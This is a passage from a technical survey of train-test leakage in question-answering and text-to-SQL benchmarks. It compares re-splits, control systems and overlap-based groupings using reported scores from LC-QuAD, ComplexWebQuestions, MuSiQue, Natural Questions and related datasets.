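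BART's score on LC-QuAD rose by 4.17 points, and the new question mix cannot easily explain the whole rise. The compositional share grew by 8.7 percentage points. Even if BART had earned its entire old score on compositional questions, this growth would have added only 3.5 points to its average. The rest must come from better scores within the levels or from BART's old zero-shot score, which is based on seven questions.

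### HGNet's lead and seven questions

HGNet is the only one of the three systems with a respectable score, so it offers the most useful test. The same calculation on LC-QuAD gives:

```
old scores, old mix     52.1
old scores, new mix     48.6
new scores, new mix     49.5

mix effect              −3.5
within-level effect     +0.9
```

If the scores are taken at face value, HGNet did slightly better within the levels after the re-split, and its overall score fell only because the test had fewer i.i.d. questions. That would mean the re-split removed no inflation from the old score.

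That conclusion is unreliable because the original LC-QuAD test set has only seven zero-shot questions. Each is worth 14.3 points of the old zero-shot score, which the calculation weights at 14.4% instead of 0.7%. One more correct answer among the seven would change the mix effect from −3.5 to about −1.6 and the within-level effect from +0.9 to about −1.2, turning HGNet's apparent improvement within the levels into a decline.

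The evidence for a change in HGNet's lead over BART is a little stronger. The lead shrank from 29.8 points to 22.9 because BART gained 4.2 points and HGNet lost 2.7. If the two systems' sampling errors are unrelated, the standard error of this change is about 2.9 points, so the narrowing is probably real. Most of it comes from BART doing better on the new questions, and HGNet remains far ahead on both splits.

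Retraining on less data complicates all these comparisons. The training set shrank by 14.5% for LC-QuAD, 15.9% for LC-QuAD 2.0 and 5.6% for QALD-9, which could lower scores without any change in leakage. The effect may be small. When Walter and Bast halved the training data of a much larger Wikidata dataset from 80,000 to 40,000 questions, F1 fell by about 2 points on that dataset's test set and on QALD-7, and rose by 0.6 to 2.6 points on three other benchmarks. A system that starts with 4,000 questions may be more sensitive to losing training data.

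### When compositional questions are the hard ones

On QALD-9, compositional questions are harder than zero-shot ones. The re-split cut the combined share of i.i.d. and compositional questions from 66% to 32%. Many of the questions lost were compositional, so the new mix is not simply more difficult.

Zero-shot questions can be easier than compositional ones because a zero-shot question may ask for only one fact about a rare relation, whereas a compositional question usually joins at least two familiar items. QALD-9 has so few training questions that many of its simple questions involve a relation that training does not cover. GrailQA raises a similar concern. Dutt, Khosla and colleagues, in *Designing harder benchmarks for evaluating zero-shot generalizability in Question Answering*, found that it is biased towards simpler questions with one or two steps, so good zero-shot scores there may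 partly reflect short queries.

### A different re-split of LC-QuAD 2.0

Diallo and Zouaq (2025), in *FRASE*, held out query templates instead of schema items. They count 30 templates in LC-QuAD 2.0, all of which occur in both training and test in the original split. Their "unknown template split" uses 24 templates for training and the other six for testing. Jiang and Usbeck did almost the reverse, testing on new relations in questions whose structure may be familiar.

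They fine-tuned Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, on each version. On the split meant to be harder, its F1 rose from 46 to 50 and its accuracy from 37 to 41. But its BLEU score, which measures how closely the wording of its queries matches the reference queries, fell from 86 to 73.

Diallo and Zouaq suggest that query length is responsible. The average test query in the new split has 36 words, compared with 16 in training, and a model trained on short queries keeps producing short ones. Short queries resemble the references less, but they may contain fewer errors and so run successfully more often. The six held-out templates may instead have answers that are easier to get right, which would make the rise a mix effect at the level of templates. Scores for each template would help to decide between the two explanations.

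Changing the wording lowered scores far more. When Phi-4 was trained on the stilted template questions and tested on the crowd workers' versions, its F1 was 27 instead of 46. The levels of generalisation don't capture this difference because they depend only on the logical form.

### What later researchers made of the re-splits

Later papers appear to have used the survey and its definitions more than the re-split data. Egami and colleagues divided their benchmark of questions about household activities into i.i.d. and compositional tests. In the compositional test, the relations and classes all appear in training, but every query has an operator that doesn't, such as COUNT, AVG or "greater than". Gu and colleagues treat functions as schema items, so under their definition a question with an unseen COUNT is zero-shot. "Compositional generalisation" scores on the two benchmarks therefore measure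 different things.

Schmidt and colleagues doubt that existing datasets of this kind can test composition. Such a test must establish that a system has mastered each part, and the same parts must occur in many combinations. Benchmarks in the QALD series consist mostly of unrelated questions and meet neither condition, and re-splitting them cannot change that. Schmidt and colleagues instead generated a new dataset over DBpedia, in which every smaller part of a complex question is also available as a separate question. Macro F1 fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and then to 0.09 as the test questions moved further from the examples the models had seen.

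Re-splitting a benchmark also doesn't correct wrong reference answers, because it only moves questions between splits. For *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked samples from 16 benchmarks by hand. They judged 38% of the 60 answers sampled from the two LC-QuAD datasets to be correct, and 62% of the 60 from QALD. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence interval for LC-QuAD runs from about 26% to 51%.

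Some queries stop working because the graph changes. Banerjee and colleagues ran the reference queries for the 6,046 test questions of LC-QuAD 2.0 on an October 2021 copy of Wikidata, and only 4,211 returned a valid answer. If such failures are more common among rare relations, they will be concentrated at the zero-shot level and can make a system look worse at generalising than it is.

### Later scores on LC-QuAD 2.0

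Newer systems score far above BART's 4.11, but their scores vary widely with what they are given. Walter and Bast fine-tuned GRISP, which drafts a query with plain-language placeholders and then searches Wikidata for items to replace them. They also retrained an older system, WikiSP, on the same 7-billion-parameter model. In *SAGA*, Zhang and Tsuda (2026) gave a language model tools for exploring the graph, without training it on the benchmark, and compared it with SPINACH, an earlier agent of the same kind. *The benefits of query-based KGQA systems for complex and temporal questions* (2025) includes a test of GPT-4o with a few worked examples and a tool for identifying entities.

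| System | Trained on LC-QuAD 2.0 | F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, with correct entities and relations supplied | yes | 92 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| GRISP | yes | 77.5 | Walter and Bast |
| WikiSP | yes | 58.9 | Walter and Bast |
| SAGA | no | 28.25 | Zhang and Tsuda |
| SPINACH | no | 25.83 | Zhang and Tsuda |
| GPT-4o, few examples | no | 14.9 | *The benefits of query-based KGQA systems for complex and temporal questions* |

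These scores are on the original questions, not on LC-QuAD 2.0*, and the test sets differ. Zhang and Tsuda, for instance, used 826 questions. Accuracy and F1 also measure different things. GPT-4o's accuracy in the same setting was 24.4, well above its F1, because that paper counts a response as accurate if it includes all the correct answers, even when it adds wrong ones.

An experiment by Walter and Bast suggests that the large gap between trained and untrained systems may have a reason other than better understanding of the questions. They trained one version of GRISP on the earlier Wikidata benchmarks, including LC-QuAD 2.0, and a second only on questions they had generated from real queries sent to Wikidata. On LC-QuAD 2.0, the first version scored 73.3 and the second 42.6. They then gave GPT-4.1 mini both versions' queries and results, without the reference query, to judge which was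 better. It rated the second version better in 36.1% of cases, the first better in 30.9%, and the rest as ties.

A language model's preference is weaker evidence than a correct reference answer, and the margin of preference is small. But if the second version had really been 30 points worse, the judge should have detected the difference. Walter and Bast conclude that LC-QuAD 2.0 rewards knowledge of its own conventions, and that researchers should not use it to assess natural generalisation. After removing names, relations and values from its 30,000 queries, they found only 45 distinct query patterns.

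This also limits what a re-split by schema items can achieve. The training set of LC-QuAD 2.0* still has over 20,000 questions built from the same small set of patterns. A system can learn the benchmark's conventions from these questions and apply them to a relation it has never seen, so even its zero-shot score may include an advantage it would not have on questions from real users.

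## Experiments that remove a known leak from the same data

Jiang and Usbeck re-split their benchmarks and then inferred leakage from the scores. Other researchers first identified a specific way in which training data gave away test answers, then split the data once with that leak and once without it. Because they knew the leak in advance, they could predict which systems should lose points. They could also include a system that should lose none, to check whether anything else had changed.

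### Seed questions in ComplexWebQuestions

ComplexWebQuestions has about seven questions for each seed question, and its original random split put questions from the same seed in both training and test. Talmor and Berant noticed the problem when they replaced their system's reader, the model that picks an answer from the snippets a search engine returns. The system can also decompose a question into simpler ones before searching. The original reader was trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. A new reader trained on 24,649 ComplexWebQuestions examples nearly doubled the system's precision@1 (the same measure as Hits@1).

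They then made version 1.1 of the benchmark by randomly dividing the seeds instead of the finished questions, so that all questions from one seed stay together. (They ignored the seed dataset's own split, which matters for systems that train on both datasets.) Precision@1 on the two development sets was:

| System | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition, reader trained on the benchmark | 55.0 | 31.1 | −23.9 |
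| Decomposition, SQuAD reader | 29.0 | 27.6 | −1.4 |
| No decomposition, reader trained on the benchmark | 47.8 | 30.6 | −17.2 |
| No decomposition, SQuAD reader | 20.4 | 20.5 | +0.1 |

The systems with the SQuAD reader are the controls. Their reader never saw the training questions, so it can't have learned to associate "1980" and "Pakistan" with a president's name, and it loses nothing when that association disappears from training. Its score would still fall if the new development questions were harder. The control's small fall therefore estimates the change in difficulty, and subtracting it from the trained system's fall leaves an estimate of the leak:

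```
trained reader               55.0 − 31.1 = 23.9
SQuAD reader                 29.0 − 27.6 =  1.4
difference of differences    23.9 −  1.4 = 22.5
```

The same calculation without decomposition gives 17.3 points.

Training on the benchmark still helped after the repartition, but much less. With decomposition, the trained system scored 3.5 points above the control on version 1.1, compared with 26 on version 1.0. The leak had also exaggerated the value of decomposition, which added 7.2 points to the trained reader's score on the old version and only 0.5 on the new one. One likely reason for the small gain is that this reader had been trained on whole questions but had to answer the simpler ones produced by decomposition. When Talmor and Berant trained it on both kinds, the system reached 35.6, which was 8 points above the control.

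### What the control system can and cannot rule out

The subtraction assumes that, without the leak, both systems would have lost the same number of points. A harder test might take more points from a high-scoring system. If it lowered all scores by the same proportion, the trained system would have lost 2.7 points to difficulty instead of 1.4, and the estimate for the leak would fall only from 22.5 to 21.2. Chance is not a serious problem either. If each development set has about 3,500 questions, a tenth of the total, the control's 1.4-point change is little more than one standard error.

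The two readers also have different architectures. If one architecture is better by a constant number of points, that advantage cancels out in the difference of differences but not in the remaining 3.5-point lead, which may reflect a better architecture as well as the benefit of training.

A reader trained on two questions about the president of Pakistan may memorise a name, but it may also learn which words in a snippet usually introduce a president. Moving the whole family of questions out of training removes both, so the 22.5 points measure everything the reader gained from shared seeds, probably including some legitimate learning.

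Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a re-split without a control. Jiang and Usbeck trained all three systems on the benchmarks, so harder questions, a less useful training set or less leakage could have lowered any of the scores.

Today the obvious control would be a language model that has not been deliberately trained on the benchmark. However, *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025) objects that researchers cannot control whether the benchmark was already in such a model's training data. This is less of a problem for a difference of differences than for an ordinary score. If the model saw the entire benchmark, its score is too high on both splits, and most of the inflation cancels out. The comparison fails if the model saw the old training questions but not the old test questions, which is plausible when benchmark builders publish only the training answers. Re-splitting then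 moves memorised questions into the test set, which raises the control's score and makes the estimated leak too large.

### Question split and query split

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues removed the overlap in query patterns that their template baseline exploits. They call the traditional division a "question split". To make their "query split", they replaced the names in the queries with variables, grouped queries that had become identical, and put each group, with all its questions, in a single part of the data.

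The template baseline can only reuse patterns from training, so it must score zero on the query split. It does so on all eight datasets, which confirms that no pattern crossed from training to test. TeBaQA's fall to zero in the 2022 re-split had no such explanation.

On the question split of Advising, a dataset of students' questions about university courses, this simple baseline scored highest, with 80% correct compared with 70% for the best neural model. That neural model, called the "copying model" below, writes a query word by word and can copy words from the question.

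The paper also reports an oracle score, the accuracy the copying model would reach if it always chose the right training pattern and filled it in correctly. This equals the share of test questions that can be answered by reusing a training pattern. The table lists it beside the model's actual accuracy.

| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Oracle score, question split | Copying model, question split | Copying model, query split |
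|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 21.7 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Scholar | 4.2 | 84 | 59 | 5 |
| GeoQuery | 3.6 | 78 | 71 | 20 |
| ATIS | 5.6 | 69 | 51 | 32 |
| IMDB | 1.5 | 47 | 26 | 9 |
| Yelp | 1.2 | 25 | 12 | 4 |
| Academic | 1.1 | 11 | 81 | 74 |

The copying model fell further on datasets with higher oracle scores, losing 70 and 96 points on the first two datasets but only 7 on Academic. Part of this pattern is trivial, because the model scored 12% on Yelp and so could lose at most 12 points there. But it scored 81% on Academic, where pattern reuse could account for at most 11 points, and kept most of that score on the query split. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suspect that Academic's simple wording helped, since every question begins with "return me".

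The copying model's errors on Advising are more direct evidence of pattern reuse than a high oracle score, because a system that composes queries could also answer the questions the oracle gets right. On the query split, 675 of the model's 705 outputs were wrong queries that matched another query in the dataset apart from the names. On ATIS, a set of questions about flights, this was true of only 68 of 347 outputs. There the model more often built something new, and it was right 32% of the time.

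### A reversal on GeoQuery

The ranking changed most clearly on GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography. On the question split, the copying model scored 71%, ahead of the 66% scored by a system from Iyer and colleagues that enlarges its training data with paraphrases. On the query split, the copying model scored 20% and the Iyer system scored 40%.

Both results behind this reversal are uncertain. The old test set had 279 questions, so the standard error of a 5-point lead is about 4 points and the two systems may have been equal. For the second result, the paper's error breakdown lists 56 correct queries out of 182 for the copying model, which is 31% rather than 20%. At 31% it would still be behind, but by 9 points, which is less than two standard errors. Even so, the copying model's score fell much more than its rival's, so the old ranking is a poor guide to performance on new queries.

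The query split of Advising is almost useless for ranking systems. The best system without help in identifying names scored 2%, so nearly all the systems are at the bottom of the scale.

### When is a query unseen?

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues repeated the comparison on ATIS and GeoQuery with another logical language instead of SQL. They retrained a different system, and this time the choice of split had only a limited effect.

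They found a likely reason in the annotations. "What state has the largest capital" and "which state 's capital city is the largest" have the same SQL query, but their forms in the other language differ because that language follows the wording more closely. The same happens on ATIS with "what flights do you have from bwi to sfo" and "i need a reservation from bwi to sfo". Splitting by SQL query keeps each pair together, but splitting by query in the other language can put one question in the training set and its paraphrase in the test set, where the paraphrase counts as new.

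The supposedly harder split may therefore have left much of the overlap in place. The authors suggest another explanation, that forms closer to the wording are more compositional and encourage a model to learn how the parts combine. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it also used a different system. Either way, a query is "unseen" only relative to a particular notation, so changing how annotators write a test question's meaning can make the same question old or new.

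The defence of the question split for narrow domains may also apply more widely. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) generated over 20,000 questions and SQL queries for 376 database designs, and 13% of the query templates covered 90% of the queries. But the questions were generated from the database designs, so the generator may have caused some of the repetition.

### One model tested on familiar and new templates

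Finegan-Dollak and colleagues had to retrain each model for the new split. Linjordet and Balog avoided this problem by testing the same trained model on questions that share templates with the training set and on questions that don't. Their dataset, DBNQA, has 894,499 questions generated from templates over DBpedia. They held some templates out for the test set, then drew the training and validation sets at random from the remaining questions, so only the validation questions share templates with training.

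They trained three neural translation models and measured BLEU. The simplest model scored 65 on validation and 41 on the test. The other two, which also use attention (a method for focusing on relevant words), scored about 85 and 54. As a check, they also split the whole dataset at random five times. Validation and test scores on these random splits differed by no more than 0.05 points on average, so the large gaps appear only when the templates are new.

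The models learned something that carries over to new templates. When Linjordet and Balog increased the training data from an eighth to the full amount, the two attention models' BLEU scores improved on the held-out templates as well as the familiar ones. However, BLEU only compares wording, so it doesn't measure how many answers were right. A query with one wrong relation can score high and still return a wrong answer.

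DBLP-QuAD, a benchmark of questions about computer science publications, has a similar comparison built in. It flags questions from held-out templates, about 19% of the test set, and *Text-to-SPARQL Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates a language model on them separately.

### Answering without the question

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue*, a reading test whose questions require two to four steps, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" They joined simple questions into longer ones and supplied 20 paragraphs with each. Different long questions can contain the same simple question, so the researchers avoided splitting two long questions between the training and test sets if they shared a simple question, the answer to one or its supporting paragraph. For comparison, they also put the leak back in by allowing this overlap.

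To measure the value of this step, they made a second version with an ordinary random split. They kept the size of the training set and the mix of two-, three- and four-step questions the same, so neither can explain the difference in F1:

| Model | Careful split | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, reads the question and all paragraphs | 42.3 | 87.3 |
| Reads the question and one selected paragraph | 32.0 | 85.1 |
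| Reads all paragraphs but not the question | 3.4 | 69.5 |

The model in the last row can't do the task because it isn't given the question. It serves the opposite purpose to the SQuAD reader, since nearly all of its score must come from regularities in the data. It probably learned which paragraphs tend to hold answers and which phrases in them are usually the answer. Its rise from 3.4 to 69.5 shows how much a system could gain from the random split without reasoning about the question.

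The random split also narrowed the gap between the other two models. The main model led the one-paragraph model by 10.3 points on the careful split but only 2.2 on the random split, even though a single paragraph never contains all the supporting information. On the random split, the main model would also have appeared to outperform people, who scored 78 F1 on a sample of MuSiQue questions.

### Smaller amounts of leakage

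In MuSiQue and ComplexWebQuestions, a random split left a large share of the test questions with closely related questions in training. Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022), in *How Train–Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*, studied smaller amounts of leakage in search systems, which rank documents for a query. Developers often train these systems on MS MARCO and ORCAS, two huge collections of web queries, and test them on small benchmarks such as Robust04, which has 250 queries over news articles. Fröbe and colleagues found near-duplicates of 69% of the Robust04 queries in the training collections.

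The researchers built training sets of 1,000 to 128,000 examples. For Robust04, one series always contained 1,000 examples made from near-duplicates of test queries, so the leaked share fell from 100% to 0.8% as the sets grew. A second series had no leakage. A third used actual test queries with their relevance judgements, as an upper limit. The researchers trained each of five models five times on each set, using different random seeds.

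The table gives scores on Robust04 and on the 2018 Common Core track, a newer benchmark with 50 queries. The metric is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results.

| Model | Robust04, no leak | Robust04, near-duplicates | Robust04, test queries | Common Core 2018, no leak | Common Core 2018, near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
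| monoT5 | 0.461 | 0.457 | 0.478 | 0.417 | 0.448 |
| monoBERT | 0.394 | 0.373 | 0.396 | 0.364 | 0.380 |
| PACRR | 0.382 | 0.364 | 0.391 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| Duet | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.224 | 0.285 | 0.301 |
| KNRM | 0.194 | 0.214 | 0.309 | 0.201 | 0.256 |

Near-duplicates lowered four of the five scores on Robust04 and raised all five on Common Core 2018. Most of the gains were not statistically significant, and they shrank as the share of leaked data fell to more realistic levels.

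Rankings still changed. On Robust04, KNRM was slightly behind Duet without leakage and slightly ahead with it. On the 2017 Common Core track, monoBERT with leakage (0.407) would have passed PACRR without it (0.406). Fröbe and colleagues conclude that comparisons may be invalid when only some models have had access to leaked queries. But the models that swapped places were nearly tied, so other small changes could reorder them too.

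The effect may be so much smaller than in ComplexWebQuestions because the type of leak is different. In ComplexWebQuestions, a related training question has the same answer as the test question. A near-duplicate in MS MARCO is paired with a web page, whereas the test asks for a news article from a different collection, so remembering the web page doesn't directly identify the right article. The authors also point to the age of the documents, since the Robust04 articles are decades older than MS MARCO and leakage helped more on the newer collections.

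### Language models on template and length splits

Pretraining exposes language models to large amounts of SQL, so holding a pattern out of a benchmark's training set may affect them less. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, tested several such models on two splits of PAUQ, a corrected version of the text-to-SQL dataset Spider. One split holds out query templates, and the other puts short queries in the training set and long ones in the test set.

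| System | Template split | Length split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 73.8 | 28.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 69.7 | 36.1 | 33.6 |
| DAIL-SQL, GPT-based, not fine-tuned | 86.0 | 66.4 | 19.6 |

The scores are execution accuracy, the percentage of generated queries that return the same result as the reference. Without scores on a random split, one can't calculate how much the new templates lowered accuracy. The length split is more informative because DAIL-SQL can serve as a control, though only a rough one because its prompt includes relevant question-query pairs as examples. Its lower score suggests that long queries are inherently harder. The two fine-tuned models lost 14 to 26 points more than DAIL-SQL, probably because they had trained only on short queries. Diallo and Zouaq suspected the same problem in their template split of LC-QuAD 2.0.

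In *Battle of the Large Language Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, now an old model, on the query splits from 2018. Its accuracy on GeoQuery rose from 15.4% to 42.3% when the prompt included one training example. The query split guarantees that this example did not share the test question's query pattern, so the model probably learned the dataset's conventions from it, such as how its queries are usually written. An untrained control can therefore score lower than a trained system for reasons unrelated to leakage.

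### A control trained on other data

Li, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Context Bank*, dealt with that problem by training the control too. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 1,501 question-query pairs from 14 databases. The control was the same model, trained the same way on 1,501 pairs from 14 other databases. Both versions could learn to write SQL in the benchmark's style, but only the first had seen material close to the test questions.

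The researchers then had language models write test questions that differed to varying degrees from the first training set. The most similar questions only reworded a training question and kept its query. In the others, roughly a quarter, half or three quarters of the query's logic was new. A final group consisted of existing questions about databases that the first training set didn't cover.

| New logic in the query | Trained on related questions | Control | Gain |
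|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 54.4 | +38.0 |
| About a quarter | 55.0 | 39.5 | +15.5 |
| About half | 45.5 | 36.5 | +9.0 |
| About three quarters | 41.0 | 40.0 | +1.0 |
| Other databases | 48.0 | 46.0 | +2.0 |

From the first row to the fourth, accuracy fell by 51.4 points for the model trained on related questions and by 14.4 points for the control, so harder questions caused some of the first model's drop. The remaining 37 points reflect the loss of overlap with training. Most of the benefit of that overlap was gone once a quarter of the logic was new, which suggests that a split that removes only exact repeats of a query could still leave a smaller advantage.

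The last steps are less certain. The group with three quarters new logic has only 100 questions, so a measured gain of 1 point could easily be a true gain or loss of 10, and Li and colleagues ran each configuration only once. In a second test based on Spider, the gains again shrank with distance, from 22.9 to 14.0 to 8.7 points, and the trained model scored below its control on the most distant questions.

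Strong recall can also come with lower scores on partly new questions. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, Gemma-4-12B, at a higher learning rate until it answered 98% of the reworded questions correctly. On questions with about half new logic, it scored 58%, 15 points below its score before fine-tuning.

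## Sorting test questions by their overlap with the training data

Researchers can also study overlap by comparing each question in the existing test set with the training data, sorting the questions into groups by overlap, and scoring each group separately. This uses answers the system has already given, so it requires no retraining, and it avoids the complications of changing the training set. But the groups contain different questions, so a gap between their scores may have causes other than overlap.

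### Repeated questions and repeated answers

Lewis and colleagues applied this design to three benchmarks for open-domain question answering, in which a system gets a factual question with no accompanying text. Natural Questions and WebQuestions come from search-engine queries, and TriviaQA comes from trivia websites.

A program could find repeated answers by looking for exact matches, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, but finding repeated questions took human judgement. The researchers drew 1,000 test questions at random from each benchmark and, for each one, listed up to 50 training questions with similar answers. Three expert annotators then marked whether any of these asked the same thing as the test question and had the same answer. In a sample of 100 questions marked twice, the annotators agreed on 93%.

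| Benchmark | Test questions repeated in training (%) | Test answers that occur in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.5 | 63.6 |
| TriviaQA | 33.6 | 71.7 |
| WebQuestions | 27.5 | 57.9 |

Most of the repeats were easy to recognise. Of 100 pairs the researchers examined, 81 differed by only a word or two, 14 required some skill at recognising paraphrases, and 5 required more skill than that. In one of the hard pairs, the test question asks which North Sea island was home to both St Aidan and St Cuthbert, while the training question asks where Aidan founded a monastery and adds that a folk-rock band shares the island's name. Repeats can be even more common in other datasets. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) reports that 81% of the validation questions in ELI5, a dataset with paragraph-length answers, have a paraphrase in its training set.

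Lewis and colleagues sorted the test questions into three groups: repeated questions, new questions whose answers appear in the training data, and new questions with new answers. The following table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions. DPR and FiD are open-book systems, which search Wikipedia and take their answers from the passages they find. T5-11B and BART are closed-book systems, which answer from what they stored in their parameters during training. The nearest-neighbour baseline returns the answer to the most similar training question.

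| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, old answer | New question, new answer | Total without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 40.9 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 | 26.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 5.1 |

The last column is not from the paper, but it follows from the other figures. Repeated questions make up 32.5% of the test set, new questions with old answers 31.1%, and new questions with new answers 36.4%. Without the repeats, the other two groups would make up 46.1% and 53.9%. For T5-11B, this gives

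```
0.461 × 22.2 + 0.539 × 9.4 = 15.3
```

Without the repeated questions, T5-11B would lose more than half of its score and FiD about a fifth. T5-11B scores highest on the repeats, 7.8 points above DPR, but trails DPR by 11 points on the rest. It would overtake DPR only if more than about 59% of the test questions were repeats. The actual share is 32.5%, so DPR leads by 4.7 points, and removing the repeats widens that lead to 11. T5-11B's advantage on the repeats is less certain, because it is a little over two standard errors in a group of about 325 questions. Its developers also trained it on the development questions, which gave it about 10% more data than the other systems had.

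The nearest-neighbour baseline can give only answers that appear in the training data, yet it matches BART overall and does slightly better on TriviaQA, scoring 28.9 to BART's 26.7. In the published version of their paper, Lewis and colleagues report an average gap of 61 points between repeated and non-repeated questions across the systems and benchmarks.

The totals without repeats would not necessarily match the scores after a re-split, because a re-split could keep the repeated questions in the test set and remove their copies from training. Systems would still answer some of these questions correctly, especially if they are easy.

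### New combinations and new names

Models scored low on new questions, so *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) examined what makes such questions difficult. The paper broke each question into its question word, verb, names of things with a Wikipedia article, and remaining phrases. A test question belongs to the overlap group if it paraphrases a training question, to the new-combination group if all its parts occur in training questions but never together in one, and to the new-name group if it names something that no training question mentions. Four expert annotators checked the automatic sorting, which covered about 70% of the Natural Questions test set.

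These groups differ from the three levels used for knowledge graphs. A question with a familiar query pattern and an unfamiliar name belongs to the new-name group here, but Gu and colleagues would count it as i.i.d.

| System | All questions | Overlap (837) | New combination (1,105) | New name (597) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 53.1 | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 71.3 | 25.9 | 33.8 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
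| BART | 26.5 | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

The open-book systems handle new names better than new combinations, and the closed-book systems do the opposite. This makes sense because a Wikipedia passage can supply facts about an unfamiliar name, while a closed-book system has nothing to consult. Liu and colleagues also found signs that closed-book systems reuse answers from similar training questions. On new combinations, 63% of T5-11B's answers occurred somewhere in training. Some overlap is expected, since by Lewis and colleagues' counts about 46% of the correct answers to non-repeated questions also occur there.

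Poor retrieval explains part of the open-book systems' difficulty. At least one of DPR's top 20 passages contains the correct answer for 89.5% of overlap questions, but for only about 75% of questions in each of the other groups. To measure this effect, Liu and colleagues gave FiD one passage containing the answer and filled the remaining places with random passages. Its score on new combinations rose from 40.0 to 46.1, and its score on overlap questions fell from 78.9 to 74.3. The gap shrank from 39 points to 28, so most of it remained even when FiD had a passage with the answer.

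A passage can contain the right answer without the information needed to recognise it. For example, one question asks who played Mary in *Christmas with the Kranks*. None of the retrieved passages mentions both the character and the film, and FiD answered with a different actress from the cast.

FiD also did worse on new combinations when the question contained a name that was common in training. For example, when asked how many farmers there are in the USA, it answered 2.2 million, the number of farms, instead of 3.2 million. Search results about the United States contain many plausible but wrong answers like this one. Some of these questions are also ambiguous. In earlier annotations of the development set, half of the questions that mention "US" have more than one reasonable interpretation.

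Liu and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the gap between groups. FiD does better on common question patterns, such as "who plays [name] in [name]", but the three groups contain similar proportions of common and rare patterns. Unfamiliar names aren't the main obstacle either. When the researchers replaced the new names in 100 questions and their passages with names from the training set, 73 of FiD's answers stayed the same.

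### Are repeated questions easier anyway?

People often ask about famous people and common facts, so the questions that recur in a dataset may be easier than the rest, even for a system that has never seen them. Lewis and colleagues note that frequent answers, such as countries, whole numbers and public figures, are rarer among questions with new answers. The 68-point gap between T5-11B's scores on repeated questions and on questions with new answers therefore can't be attributed to memory alone.

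Scoring a control system on the same groups helps separate the effect of question difficulty from that of overlap. As in the ComplexWebQuestions experiment, the control's score gap between groups estimates the difference in difficulty. Subtracting that gap from the trained system's gap estimates how much the trained system gained from the overlap.

*Learning to Retrieve Passages without Supervision* (Ram, Shachaf and colleagues, 2021) reports the scores needed for this comparison for three ways of finding relevant Wikipedia passages. BM25 is a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Spider, the paper's own system, learned only from unlabelled Wikipedia text. DPR's retriever learned from each benchmark's training questions. The paper gives each retriever's scores on the full test sets and on Lewis and colleagues' questions with new answers. We can calculate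 the scores on the other questions from these and the group sizes.

The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one of the top 20 passages contains the answer:

| Benchmark | Retriever | Answer occurs in training | New answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | DPR | 86.6 | 68.7 | 17.9 |
| | BM25 | 67.1 | 55.5 | 11.6 |
| | Spider | 72.6 | 60.7 | 11.9 |
| TriviaQA | DPR | 88.9 | 56.4 | 32.5 |
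| | BM25 | 84.4 | 56.0 | 28.4 |
| | Spider | 83.8 | 55.6 | 28.2 |
| WebQuestions | DPR | 84.7 | 60.0 | 24.7 |
| | BM25 | 68.8 | 53.6 | 15.2 |
| | Spider | 74.0 | 54.8 | 19.2 |

BM25 can't memorize training questions, yet its score gap between the overlap groups is 62% to 88% as large as DPR's. On Natural Questions, easier questions probably account for about 12 points of DPR's 18-point gap, leaving about 6 that overlap could explain. On TriviaQA, overlap could explain only about 4 of the 32 points.

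These results are for finding passages, not answering questions. A passage counts as a success if it contains the answer's text, and a common answer such as "2" or "United States" can appear in an irrelevant passage, so common answers look easier than they are. The overlapping group also combines repeated questions with new questions whose answers appear in the training data, so it probably understates the effect of exact repetition. Difficulty alone cannot explain BART's score of 0.8% on questions with new answers, since FiD answered 34.5% of them correctly.

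Comparing two models on the same questions avoids the need to compare different groups of questions. In *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of BART on the same question-answering datasets, but gave one of them extra synthetic examples of simple numerical reasoning. They scored both versions only on test questions that had no similar example in either training set. The extra examples improved performance by 9.0% on 652 questions from DROP and by 25.7% on 197 from ROPES, another reading test. Easier questions can't explain the gain because both versions answered the same ones, and memory is an unlikely explanation because neither version had trained on similar examples. The result shows that the model can generalise, but it doesn't measure how much of an existing score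 comes from memory.

### Overlap with a language model's pretraining data

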